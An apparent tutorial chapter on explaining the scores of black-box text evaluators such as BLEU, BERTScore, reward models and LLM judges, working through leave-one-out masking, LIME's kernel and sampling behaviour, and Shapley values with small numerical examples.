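# Explaining the Judgements of Black-Box Text Evaluators with Surrogate Models and Token Importance Scores

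## Evaluators that give a score without a reason

An automatic text evaluator is a program that grades a text by returning a number, a label such as "harmful", or a verdict that one of two texts is better. People who build translation systems, summarizers and chatbots rely on these programs because their systems produce far more text than anyone could grade by hand. Older evaluators count words, but newer ones are neural networks with millions or billions of parameters, and nobody can read the reason for a grade from those parameters. These learned systems are called black-box evaluators because they score or compare texts without giving a reason. Researchers try to explain the grades from outside, by changing a text and watching how the score changes, or by fitting a simple model to the evaluator's outputs.

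### BLEU, which anyone can check

BLEU, a machine translation metric from 2002, is an example of a readable evaluator. It compares a machine's translation with a human translation, called the reference. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Machine Translation* (Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2024) discusses the English sentence "Things became complicated" and its faulty German translation "Die Dinge bekamen kompliziert". The correct verb is "wurden" (became); "bekamen" means "received".

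Three of the four words match the reference "Die Dinge wurden kompliziert", a precision of 3/4. Of the three pairs of neighbouring words, only "Die Dinge" matches, a precision of 1/3. BLEU multiplies the geometric mean of such precisions by a brevity penalty, which lowers the score of translations shorter than the reference. Here both have four words, so there is no penalty, and the score from single words and pairs alone is √(3/4 × 1/3) = 0.5. The standard version also counts runs of three and four words. None match here, so without a correction this sentence would get zero, which is one reason people usually compute BLEU over a whole test set. Anyone can redo the calculation and see that "bekamen" lowered the score.

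The same calculation shows that BLEU cannot detect when two sentences mean the same thing in different words. "Alles wurde schwieriger" ("everything became more difficult") is a loose but sensible translation, but it scores zero because it shares no word with the reference.

BLEU is still widely used. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025 and found BLEU in 81.5% of those on machine translation. Leiter and colleagues suspect that this is partly because researchers distrust metrics whose workings they cannot see, but they also list cost, easy comparison with older results and reviewers who do not demand better metrics. Yang and colleagues point to old datasets with a single reference per sentence. Neither paper isolates the effect of transparency.

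### Three kinds of black-box evaluator

A *learned metric* takes a candidate text together with its source, a reference, or both, and returns a number. BERTScore uses a language model to turn each token, or word piece, into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that depends on the token's context. It then matches tokens in the candidate and reference by the similarity of their embeddings. COMET-22 is trained on human ratings of earlier translations and computes a score from embeddings of the source, the translation and the reference. COMETKiwi, a related metric, doesn't use a reference.

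The scale of such a score can also mislead. BERTScore's values tend to fall in a narrow band, so 0.74 may be ordinary for a bad text. Leiter and colleagues describe how one group of researchers lost trust in BERTScore because it gave that score to a nonsensical output.

A *reward model* takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which developers use to train language models. In the usual design, as *RRC* (2026) describes it, a language model reads prompt and response together, and a linear formula maps its last internal state to the score. The training data are pairs of responses in which somebody has marked the better one. The Bradley–Terry model links scores to preferences:

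P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the score. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning. Only the difference enters the formula, so scores of 5 and 4 carry the same information as −20 and −21, and a single score on its own has no fixed meaning. Nor does the formula contain any term for *why* A won. People may have preferred one answer for its accuracy and another for its tone, and, as *Open Rubric System* (2026) points out, the scalar compresses all of it into a single number.

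An *LLM judge* is a large language model instructed to grade, classify or compare texts. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) lists its inputs as the texts (one at a time, in pairs or in a list), the criteria and, optionally, a reference. The judge outputs a score, ranking or label, and can add an explanation or suggestions for improvement. This section includes LLM judges because the explanation is also generated text. It may not describe the computation that produced the score, and a reader can't tell by reading it whether it does.

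The distinction between reward models and LLM judges is becoming less clear. For tasks without a simple check of correctness, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese language models, replaces the scalar reward model with the model under training, which also acts as the judge and is guided by rubrics (lists of criteria). *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) writes the general form of a rubric score as a weighted sum, Σ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y), where s is how well response y to prompt x meets criterion cₖ and wₖ is the weight of that criterion. This is easier to interpret than a single number because the reader can see which criterion lowered the total. However, when a language model supplies each s, the score for each criterion is still unexplained.

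### Where the scores go

The most visible use is comparing systems. Yang and colleagues found that LLM judges appeared in under 1% of text-generation papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, when 43% used human evaluation. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) note in *LLJ Cards* that social scientists now use them too.

Translation researchers kept using the older metrics for longer, with some justification. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) reported the results of the 2025 round of a yearly competition in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*. Evaluators built on large language models were best at ranking whole translation systems, but simpler baselines, including BERTScore, agreed better with people on individual passages.

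The 2026 results look different. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team on its translation models, reproduces them. On an average of passage-level and system-level agreement with human ratings, a judge built on Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.830, against 0.736 for COMET-22 and 0.677 for BERTScore. The choice of model matters a good deal, since a judge built on the older Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.697, below the 0.746 of chrF, a metric that counts matching runs of characters. The Hunyuan team uses an LLM judge as its main measure.

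Filtering training data is less visible and happens on a much larger scale. In the dominant method since 2024, according to *propella-1* (2026), a large language model rates a sample of web documents for "educational value". Developers then train a small classifier to copy those ratings, run it over the whole collection and discard whatever falls below a threshold. For *Edu-QuRating* (2026), researchers scored 322 million rows of web text in about 72 hours on 32 GPUs, and kept only documents above the median on factual accuracy, lesson engagement and pedagogical structure.

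Nobody reviews decisions one by one at that scale. A score may also depend on something other than what its label names. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rephrasing a text in the style of Wikipedia can raise its "educational" score enough for it to pass the filter.

Developers also use scores to train models directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. A quirk in the scoring can therefore change how the trained model usually responds. Rankings can be used in a similar way. Anthropic states in *Claude's new constitution* that its Claude models rank possible responses, and that these rankings can help train later versions.

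### Explaining an evaluator from outside

A neural evaluator needs a separate explanation, unlike a decision tree or a short formula, which a person can follow directly. A *post-hoc explanation* comes from another program, the explainer, which works on a finished evaluator without changing it.

An evaluator M gives a text x the score M(x). A *local explanation* is an account of why M gave x that score. It often consists of *token importance scores*, one number per token for its contribution to the judgement. These form an *importance distribution* when they are rescaled so that none is negative and they sum to one. A common way to get them is *masking*, which means removing or replacing part of the text and measuring how M's score changes. A *counterfactual rewrite* is a more careful edit that changes one property of the text and keeps everything else as constant as possible.

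A *global explanation* describes how M behaves over many texts. One form is the *surrogate model*. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022), an earlier version of the work by Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, defines it as an interpretable model trained to emulate M. For example, a decision tree might predict a reward model's scores from length, politeness and the number of factual claims. A surrogate's *fidelity* is how often, or how closely, its outputs match M's on a stated set of texts. One can also fit a surrogate to variations of a single text, and it then serves as a local explanation.

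An explainer's options depend on how much of the evaluator it can access. With outputs only, it can submit texts and read their scores, which works for any evaluator, including one behind a commercial interface. With gradients, it can calculate how the score would respond to a tiny change in each token's embedding. With the full weights, it can inspect the embeddings, the attention weights (which govern how information flows between tokens) and every other intermediate value. Leiter and colleagues warn that no level of access guarantees truer explanations.

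### Eight letters, or a wrong verb

An explanation that is "true" in this sense is called *faithful*, meaning that it accurately reflects what determined the evaluator's output. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces people or matches the reasons they would give. Leiter and colleagues illustrate the difference with the German sentence from above. Suppose a metric gives "Die Dinge bekamen kompliziert" a score of 0.8. One explanation for the score is that "bekamen" is the wrong verb but the meaning is easy to infer. Another is that "Die Dinge" has eight letters.

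A translator will find the first sensible and the second absurd. That settles plausibility and nothing else. Imagine two evaluators. The verb evaluator starts at 1.0 and deducts 0.2 for a wrong word whose meaning remains clear. The letter evaluator counts the letters in the first two words and divides by ten. On the original sentence they agree exactly, and both explanations read the same whichever evaluator is behind the score. Only further scores separate them:

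| Translation | Verb evaluator | Letter evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Die Dinge bekamen kompliziert | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Die Dinge wurden kompliziert | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Die Sachen bekamen kompliziert | 0.8 | 0.9 |

("Sachen" is another word for "things", one letter longer than "Dinge".)

Evidence for faithfulness therefore has to come from the evaluator's behaviour or its internals, and a few edits can't rule out every other explanation. A third evaluator that searched for the string "wurden", giving 1.0 if it was there and 0.8 if not, would match the verb evaluator on all three lines even though it contains no knowledge of German. A completely faithful explanation of a large network may be impossible, because it would have to put the whole computation into terms a person can follow. In practice, explanations are faithful to different degrees, and researchers have to test how faithful they are.

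### Who needs which kind of explanation

Leiter and colleagues distinguish four goals for explanations, and faithfulness is essential to two of them.

Developers diagnosing an evaluator want to know why it gave a high score where people gave a low one. An unfaithful explanation leads them to fix the wrong thing. If it is also plausible, it is in a way worse, because it can persuade them that nothing needs fixing. For example, if a data filter rewards Wikipedia-like prose, a fluent paragraph on a document's educational merits doesn't help the developer discover this.

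Checking for social bias has the same requirement. An explanation might reveal, for example, that a metric gives male names more weight than female names in otherwise identical sentences. This matters to regulators, managers, and people who receive texts that an evaluator selected or that were written by a model it helped to train. If the explanation omits a factor that affected the score, the bias goes unnoticed.

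The other two goals concern the text more than the evaluator. A language learner or a professional translator wants to know which words to fix, and an annotator wants a first draft of error marks to correct. Leiter and colleagues argue that faithfulness is desirable but not necessary for these goals. If the score is right and an expert finds the explanation convincing, the explanation very probably describes the translation's real faults, even if it doesn't reflect how the metric produced the score.

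The argument holds if its premises do. The language learner lacks the expertise to tell whether the score is right, and so has to rely on someone else having tested both the metric and its explanations against expert judgement. Leiter and colleagues acknowledge that plausible explanations could lead users to trust a weak metric, which they call unethical.

Whether the explanation is true of the evaluator and whether the judgement is right are therefore separate questions that need different evidence. To check the explanation, one compares it with what the evaluator does, e.g. by editing the text as in the table. Checking the judgement requires comparing the scores with something outside the evaluator, such as expert ratings or the results of acting on the scores. The answers to the two questions can differ. Even when both are yes for one sentence, the evaluator can be useless on the next: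 "Eight letters" is a faithful account of the letter evaluator, and a translator might agree that the sentence deserves 0.8, but that agreement would not carry over to other sentences.

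## Masking words and fitting a linear model to one judgement

The edited German sentences in the previous section worked because somebody had already guessed that the evaluator might be counting letters. Without such a guess, an explainer can mask many combinations of words, record each score and fit a simple linear model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the best-known procedure of this kind, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. They built it for classifiers, but it needs only numerical outputs. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) fits the same kind of model to a reward model's scores, and *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) uses a word-importance explainer as one stage in explaining an LLM judge's decisions.

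LIME returns a short list of words with weights. The weights depend on choices the user makes before sending the first query, and several of those choices have no neutral setting.

### What to mask and what to put in its place

The user first chooses which units of text to mask. LIME's text version treats a text as a bag of words, so it masks either every occurrence of a word or none. If "good" occurs ten times in a review, one deletion removes all ten, as Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) point out in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*. This keeps the number of units down, but it can't separate the "good" in "good plot" from the one in "not good". Word pieces are closer to the evaluator's actual input, but half a word means little to a person, and a long response contains thousands of them. Phrases keep a negation together with the word it negates. Larger units also need fewer queries, but they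 don't show which word inside the unit mattered. *Jevidence* (2026) masks whole units of a document.

Any explanation made of text units can also hardly express an abstract reason, because it has to point at specific tokens (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*). If a judge marks an answer down for condescension, a word-based explanation can at best highlight the places where the tone is most obvious.

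The next choice is which input to mask. With COMET-22, masking the translation shows which of the translator's words raised or lowered the score, and masking the reference shows which words of the human version the metric relied on. For a reward model, one usually masks the response and keeps the prompt fixed. *DeltaTrace* (2026) does the reverse for language models in general, masking words in the prompt and measuring how probable a stored response remains. An LLM judge's input also includes instructions and criteria, and masking those can show whether a criterion has any effect.

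The simplest importance score comes from masking one unit at a time. The *leave-one-out score* of unit i, also known as its erasure score, is

M(x) − M(x with unit i masked)

so a positive value means that the unit raised the score. Even for a metric as simple as BLEU, the result depends heavily on what takes the unit's place. In the previous section, "Die Dinge bekamen kompliziert" scored 0.5 against the reference "Die Dinge wurden kompliziert", counting single words and pairs, and "bekamen" was plainly the word at fault. Here are three ways of getting rid of it:

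| Treatment of "bekamen" | New score | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | 0.51 | −0.01 |
| Replace it with a meaningless placeholder | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Replace it with "wurden" | 1.00 | −0.50 |

Deleting "bekamen" improves the precisions, but the brevity penalty cancels almost all of the gain. A placeholder fails to match the reference, just as "bekamen" did. Only a comparison with the right verb shows how much the error lowered the score. Deleting "Die" destroys the one matching pair and reduces the score to zero, so "Die" gets an importance of 0.5. An explainer that deletes or blanks words would therefore correctly attribute the score to "Die Dinge" but almost entirely miss the mistake. An importance score always compares a word with its replacement, so readers need to know the replacement to interpret the number.

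Deletion also moves the words that follow. In the evaluator that counts the letters of the first two words, deleting "Die" brings "bekamen" into the count and raises the score from 0.8 to 1.2. Explainers can avoid this in several ways. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces the word with a dedicated mask token. It describes this as standard for text but notes that every masking method has some weakness. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) leaves the text unchanged and blocks every position from attending to the masked token. This keeps every word in place but requires access to the model's internals. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the position but lets any token in the vocabulary fill it, so the original word is compared with the words that might have occurred there rather than with a gap.

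A text of N tokens needs N masked queries, which becomes expensive when the evaluator is a large network. With access to gradients there is a shortcut. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, define a token's score as the change in a reward model's output when the padding token (a filler that almost never occurs inside a response) replaces it. They then approximate all N scores at once:

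score of token i ≈ ∇ᵢR · (eᵢ − e_pad)

Here eᵢ is the token's embedding, e_pad is the padding token's embedding and ∇ᵢR is the gradient, the rate at which the reward R changes as eᵢ moves. The formula assumes that the slope at the original token stays the same all the way to the padding token, which is a large distance for a linear approximation in a deep network. Wu and colleagues accept that the resulting scores can be noisy, and reduce the effect of the noise by giving every token the reward of its whole reasoning step plus an extra share based on its score. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model trained with these token rewards solved 40.3% of the AIME 2024 competition problems, compared with 28.8% when the same training rewarded only correct final answers. The scores evidently contain useful information, but a gain in training is only indirect evidence that each score is close to the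 exact leave-one-out value.

### LIME's random deletions

Leave-one-out scores miss important words when other words in the text can produce the same result. Mardaoui and Garreau give the example of a rule that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything", and returns 0 otherwise. In a review with all three words, deleting any one of them leaves the result at 1, so all three get a leave-one-out score of zero even though they are the only words that affect the result. To detect their effect, an explainer has to mask several words at once.

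LIME does this at random. It describes each variant of the text by a list z of ones and zeros, one per unit, with 1 for present and 0 for masked. It then looks for a linear formula

g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d

that stays close to the evaluator's outputs, by minimising

Σ π(z) · (M(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over all the variants. The kernel π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²) gives each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original text x, and the width σ controls how fast it shrinks. For text, LIME uses the cosine distance. The penalty Ω(g) is zero if at most K words have a non-zero weight and infinite otherwise, which rules out longer explanations. Because trying every set of K words would take too long, LIME picks K words with the Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small weights to exactly zero, and then refits their weights by least squares. The objective also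 allows other simple models, such as a small decision tree with its depth as the penalty.

Mardaoui and Garreau analysed the standard software as it stood in October 2020. By default it creates 5,000 variants. For each one it draws the number of words to delete, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, and then draws the words. They write the width as ν, with a default of 0.25, and show that a variant lacking a fraction t of the words gets the weight

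exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / 2ν²)

This weight is 0.98 when a tenth of the words are missing, 0.50 when half are missing and 0.02 when nine tenths are missing. The average variant has lost about half its words, so the default explanation is only loosely local and depends a good deal on texts that hardly resemble the original.

Ribeiro and colleagues describe two limits of this kind of formula. It can't explain behaviour that has no counterpart in the chosen units. For example, the presence or absence of image patches can't explain why a model calls sepia-toned photographs "retro". There may also be no faithful linear explanation if the evaluator is far from linear even close to the original text. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the variants and showing the user the result.

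### Eight scores and two explanations

An invented evaluator with only three units makes the effect of the kernel visible. Say that a is a polite opening, b is a factual claim and c is the citation that supports it. The evaluator's score is

0.2 + 0.1a + 0.1c + 0.4bc

so the claim is worth nothing without its citation. With three units there are eight possible variants, and the explainer can query them all:

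| a | b | c | Score | Fit with equal weights | Fit to the full text and single deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

With a very wide kernel, all eight rows count equally. Each unit is present in half of them, so its weight is the average score with the unit minus the average score without it. For c this is 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.3. The weights for a and b are 0.1 and 0.2, and the intercept is 0.1. The formula is off by 0.1 on every row, and its R-squared, the share of the variation in the scores that it reproduces, is 0.78.

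With a very narrow kernel, only the full text and the three single deletions affect the fit. The weights become 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, the same as the leave-one-out scores. The formula fits those four rows perfectly because it has four free parameters. Its predictions are badly wrong when more than one word is removed, and it gives −0.2 for the empty text.

The evaluator is the same in both cases, and only the kernel width has changed. Is the claim worth 0.2 or 0.4? Removing it from this particular answer costs 0.4, because the citation is there. Averaged over variants with and without the citation, it contributes 0.2. Both numbers are right, but they answer different questions, and a list of highlighted words doesn't indicate which question it answers. The narrow fit also counts the joint effect of b and c twice: its weights add up to 1.0, although the full text scores only 0.6 more than the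 empty one. (Shapley values, the subject of the next section, are a rule for dividing such joint effects.)

LIME's default width falls in between, giving roughly 0.10, 0.31 and 0.41 when it uses each of the eight variants once. A limit of K = 2 would drop the polite opening from the equally weighted explanation and lower its R-squared to 0.72. Changing the width or K would not show that the claim and the citation only work together, because a linear formula has no term for their interaction.

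### Which number to explain

Learned metrics return one score, which the explainer can use directly. For a reward model, only differences between scores are meaningful, which suggests explaining r(A) − r(B), the lead of response A over response B. If the explainer masks words only in response A, subtracting r(B) changes only the intercept, because r(B) stays constant. The subtraction matters when the explainer masks words in the prompt, because a shorter prompt may raise or lower both scores together, and taking the difference removes that shared shift.

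A word's importance can change greatly if we explain the preference probability from the Bradley–Terry formula instead of the score difference. Suppose deleting a word lowers r(A) by one point. If A and B had equal scores, A's chance of winning falls from 0.50 to 0.27. If A was five points ahead, it falls from 0.993 to 0.982. On the probability scale, the word looks about twenty times less important in the second comparison, only because A had a large lead. The score difference is better for finding out what the reward model responds to, but a user who wants to know what could overturn the verdict may prefer the probability.

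An LLM judge may return only a verdict, which is a poor target for masking because most deletions don't change it. Token probabilities, if the provider reveals them, give more information. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) calculates a verdict probability by dividing the total probability of all tokens that would express "yes" by the total for "yes" and "no" tokens together. It notes that the sampled verdict discards most of this information. *TrustJudge* (2025) points out the same problem with graded scores, where very different distributions can have the same most likely score. Suppose a judge gives a probability of 0.55 to a score of 4 and 0.45 to a score of 5, and removing a word changes these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1. The most likely score is still 4, so the word seems irrelevant, but the expected score has dropped from 4.45 to 4.1.

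The expected score also tends to be a better judgement than the most likely score. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared the two on human preferences, using GPT-4o and three smaller models, and the expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. They also found that the distribution narrows if the judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict. When GPT-4o rated single responses on the RewardBench dataset, the average standard deviation was 0.103 of the scale without reasoning and 0.039 with it.

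The narrowing is extreme in a newer judge, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) had language models check factual claims against evidence and choose one of four verdicts, in a format that puts a reasoning field before the verdict field. Xu recorded the probability that gpt-oss-120b assigned to the verdict it produced. Over 279 responses, the median was 1.000 and the lowest value was 0.99998. The model has already reached its conclusion in the reasoning field, and the verdict token only copies it.

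That number gives an explainer almost no information. If deleting a word only weakens the case for the verdict, the number will stay at 1.000, until some deletion reverses the reasoning and the probability of the original verdict drops to nearly zero. The judge may also have considered an alternative whose probability is negligible. In 57 of the responses, the benchmark's label was "conflicting evidence" but the model had picked a side, and "conflicting" was not among the twenty most likely tokens in any of them. Yet when Xu asked two other judges, in a fresh conversation, about claims on which they had made the same mistake, they identified the evidence as two-sided in about two thirds of cases.

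There are ways around this, though each changes what is being explained. One is to run the judge many times on every variant and use the share of runs that end in a given verdict, which is sound but multiplies the number of runs. Another is to treat the stored reasoning as part of the output, as *DeltaTrace* does, and measure how much less probable the whole response becomes when words in the prompt are missing. The explanation then covers everything the judge wrote, of which the verdict is a very small part.

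Reading the verdict before the judge generates any reasoning takes the least compute, but it can fail badly. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked five small open-weight judges to name the better of two responses with a single character. Three Qwen3 models would have begun with something other than a permitted character on 12% to 49% of the pairs in a benchmark of technical questions. One can still force an answer on such pairs by comparing the probabilities of the two permitted characters. But when the researchers swapped the order of the responses, the forced answer switched to the other response on 89.7% of these pairs, compared with 47.5% when the judge wrote out its answer. In nearly all the cases where the forced answer switched, it had picked whichever response came first. An explainer that masked words on those pairs would be studying a preference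 for the first position. Overall accuracy hardly changed in most conditions, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would not notice this problem.

Villuri and colleagues recommend reporting how often a judge begins with a verdict. For masking, this rate should be measured on the masked variants as well as the original text, because small changes can shift it. For one model, changing the two permitted characters from X and Y to 1 and 2 raised the rate from 51% to 68%. Removing the reasoning also changes the judge, so an explanation of the version without reasoning may not apply to the version that reasons.

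### Noise, cost and broken sentences

A language model can return different answers to the same text, so a change after masking a word may have nothing to do with that word. In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) argue that comparing one output from before the edit with one from after it is therefore insufficient. Their method replaces a token with a close neighbour in meaning, samples many outputs for both versions of the text, and tests whether outputs differ more between the two versions than within one.

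Having the model always choose its most likely token doesn't guarantee stable results either. Xu used this setting to send identical prompts to gpt-oss-120b through two hosting services, and the verdicts agreed in 217 of 279 cases (77.8%). If an explainer's queries switched services halfway through, more than a fifth of the verdicts could change even if no words were masked.

For numerical scores, we can easily estimate how many runs are needed. Suppose that a judge's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that masking a certain word changes the average score by 0.2. With 50 runs of the original and 50 runs of the masked text, the standard error of the difference is 0.1, so the effect is only just distinguishable from noise. Testing 30 words this way takes 1,550 runs. Regression needs fewer runs because every variant contributes to the estimate for every word.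 If each word is missing from a random half of the variants and all variants count equally, about 100 variants, each scored once, give the same standard error for all 30 words. This assumes that the score is close to linear in the words. Otherwise, the part of the score that the linear model can't fit acts as additional noise.

LIME's default of 5,000 queries dates from a time when each query took little computation. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest on a laptop in under three seconds. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) still used this default to explain a small language model that predicts court decisions. Sending 5,000 requests to a large judge to explain one grade is rarely worthwhile, and recent work uses far fewer. *Jevidence* allows LIME 32 masked queries per question in its comparison. Its own method trains a single explainer in advance and reuses it for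 all questions instead of fitting a new surrogate each time. Using few queries limits the choice of units. With 32 variants one can estimate weights for ten sentences, but with 40 words there are more unknowns than scores, and the answer depends on how the fitting procedure picks its K words.

Masked texts are also unlike the evaluator's training data. In an example from *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), deleting words turns "The movie was bad" into "movie bad". This may be harmless for a sentiment classifier, but a translation metric or a judge of writing quality is supposed to give broken sentences lower scores. Deleting "was" may lower the score by making the sentence ungrammatical, and the explainer will then mark "was" as an important word.

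Mihaila and colleagues have a language model fill the gaps instead. For each pattern of masked words, it writes one fluent sentence that keeps the unmasked words. Half of the sentences are meant to preserve the classifier's original label and the other half to change it. The researchers tested 150 sentences with 20 variants each and checked whether the importance scores ranked the words marked by human annotators above the other words. On this measure, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their method reached 0.681 for film reviews and 0.598 for ungrammatical sentences, which is 34% and 135% better than LIME, respectively.

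Those percentages make the method look somewhat better than it is. They imply that LIME scored about 0.25 on the ungrammatical sentences, far below chance, so its ranking there was partly reversed and easy to beat. Agreement with annotators also measures how plausible an explanation is, and the classifier may have had other reasons for its judgement. The procedure is somewhat circular too. It preferentially masks words that already look important, such as strong sentiment words, and prompts the language model to replace them with something that changes the label. Part of the importance those words then receive may come from the language model's associations between words and labels. Fluent variants solve a real problem, but generating them adds a second black box whose output also needs checking.

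### What LIME recovers when the right answer is known

If LIME can't explain a simple model, there is little reason to trust it with a neural evaluator. Mardaoui and Garreau worked out mathematically what LIME returns for simple models. They showed that as the number of variants grows, the weights converge to fixed values that depend only on the model, the text and LIME's settings, and derived a formula for those values.

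Under this formula, the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. Apart from sampling noise, the explanation of an evaluator that averages several scoring models is therefore the average of their explanations, and the explanation of a difference between two reward scores is the difference between their explanations.

LIME does well on small decision trees that test whether certain words are present. If the model only checks for one word, that word gets a weight of 1 and all others get 0. For the rule with "food", "about" and "everything", a long review and a very wide kernel, the formulas for LIME's weights give about 0.7 for "food", 0.2 for each of the other two words and almost nothing for the rest of the review. Leave-one-out gave all three zero. The larger weight for "food" makes sense because that word is enough by itself. But readers can't tell from the weights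 alone that "about" and "everything" have to occur together, because a rule that adds 0.7 for "food" and 0.2 for each of the other two would get the same explanation.

The linear models in the analysis multiply each word's TF-IDF value by a coefficient and sum the results. TF-IDF values are word counts that give more weight to rare words, scaled so that the vector of values has length one. With a wide kernel, LIME returns about 1.36 times each word's true contribution. The factor is above 1 mainly because of the scaling, since deleting some words raises the values of those that remain. LIME still ranks the words correctly because the factor is the same for every word. The proof assumes an infinitely wide kernel, but 100 runs at the default width matched the prediction closely. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and Luxburg, 2020), an earlier analysis of LIME for tables of numbers, also found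 weights proportional to the slope of a linear model, and showed that poorly chosen settings can make LIME miss an important feature.

The guarantee on sample size is much weaker. For a text with d distinct words and scores no larger than 1 in absolute value, the weights are within ε of their final values, with probability at least 1 − η, if the number of variants is at least of the order of

d⁹ · e^(10/ν²) · log(8d/η) / ε²

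With 30 words and the default width, the first two factors alone come to about 6 × 10⁸². This bound is sufficient but evidently far from necessary, given how well 5,000 variants did in the experiments, so it is unsuitable for choosing the number of queries. It does indicate that longer texts and narrower kernels need more queries. A narrow kernel gives most variants a weight close to zero, which leaves few to inform the fit. The user therefore has to trade off keeping the explanation close to the original text against getting the same explanation when the procedure is repeated.

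Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width. In one of their examples, the word "came" has a negative weight at ν = 0.1 and a positive weight above 0.2, so whether the word counts for or against the prediction depends on the width. Researchers have since proposed many modified versions of LIME, and *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) catalogues them by the problem they address, such as instability.

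Running LIME again with new random deletions is an easy way to detect sampling noise, and repeating it at several widths detects cases like "came". Neither test establishes that the formula describes the evaluator well. The convergence result should also hold for any neural evaluator that always gives the same text the same score, because the list of deleted words completely determines each variant, but the weights may converge on a poor approximation. In the three-unit example, there is no sampling noise because the explainer has queried every possible variant, yet the equally weighted formula is still wrong by 0.1 on all eight.

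## Sharing a score among the words with Shapley values

In the three-unit example from the previous section, the leave-one-out scores of the polite opening (a), the claim (b) and the citation (c) sum to 1.0, although the units together add only 0.6 to the evaluator's score. The sum is too high because it counts the 0.4 that b and c add only when both are present twice, once for each unit.

The Shapley value divides such joint effects instead of counting them twice. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a rule for sharing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are units of text and the proceeds are the score.

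### Averaging over every order

Start with the fully masked text and unmask the units one at a time, crediting each unit with the change in score when it appears. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all of them:

| Order | Credit to a | Credit to b | Credit to c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| a, c, b | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| b, a, c | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
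| b, c, a | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| c, a, b | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| c, b, a | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The joint 0.4 goes to whichever of b and c comes second. Each comes second in half the orders, so each gets 0.2 of it on average. Every row sums to 0.6, so the averages also sum to 0.6.

In general, for a set N of n units, the Shapley value of unit i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

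The sum runs over every subset S of the other units, and v(S) is the score of the text when only the units in S are unmasked. The fraction is the share of orderings of the units in which exactly the units in S come before i.

Weighting the subsets differently gives other measures. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dimensions of Power* that leave-one-out uses only the case where all other units are present, while the Banzhaf value gives every subset the same weight. The equally weighted regression in the previous section computed Banzhaf values, which match the Shapley values there because the units interact only in pairs. For an evaluator that gives one point if all three units are present and nothing otherwise, the Shapley values are 1/3 each, but the Banzhaf values are 1/4 each and leave a quarter of the point unassigned.

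### What the axioms guarantee

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms, which *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) lists as efficiency, symmetry, linearity and the null-player property. Each axiom guarantees less than it may seem to, especially about causes.

*Efficiency* means that the values sum to v(N) − v(∅), the gap between the scores of the full and the fully masked text. But a value doesn't predict what an edit will do. The claim's value is 0.2, but deleting the claim lowers the score by 0.4 if the citation is present and by nothing if it isn't. The values also make a poor surrogate for partly masked texts. The formula 0.2 + 0.1a + 0.2b + 0.3c is exact for the full and fully masked texts, but 0.2 too high for every variant that has only one of b and c.

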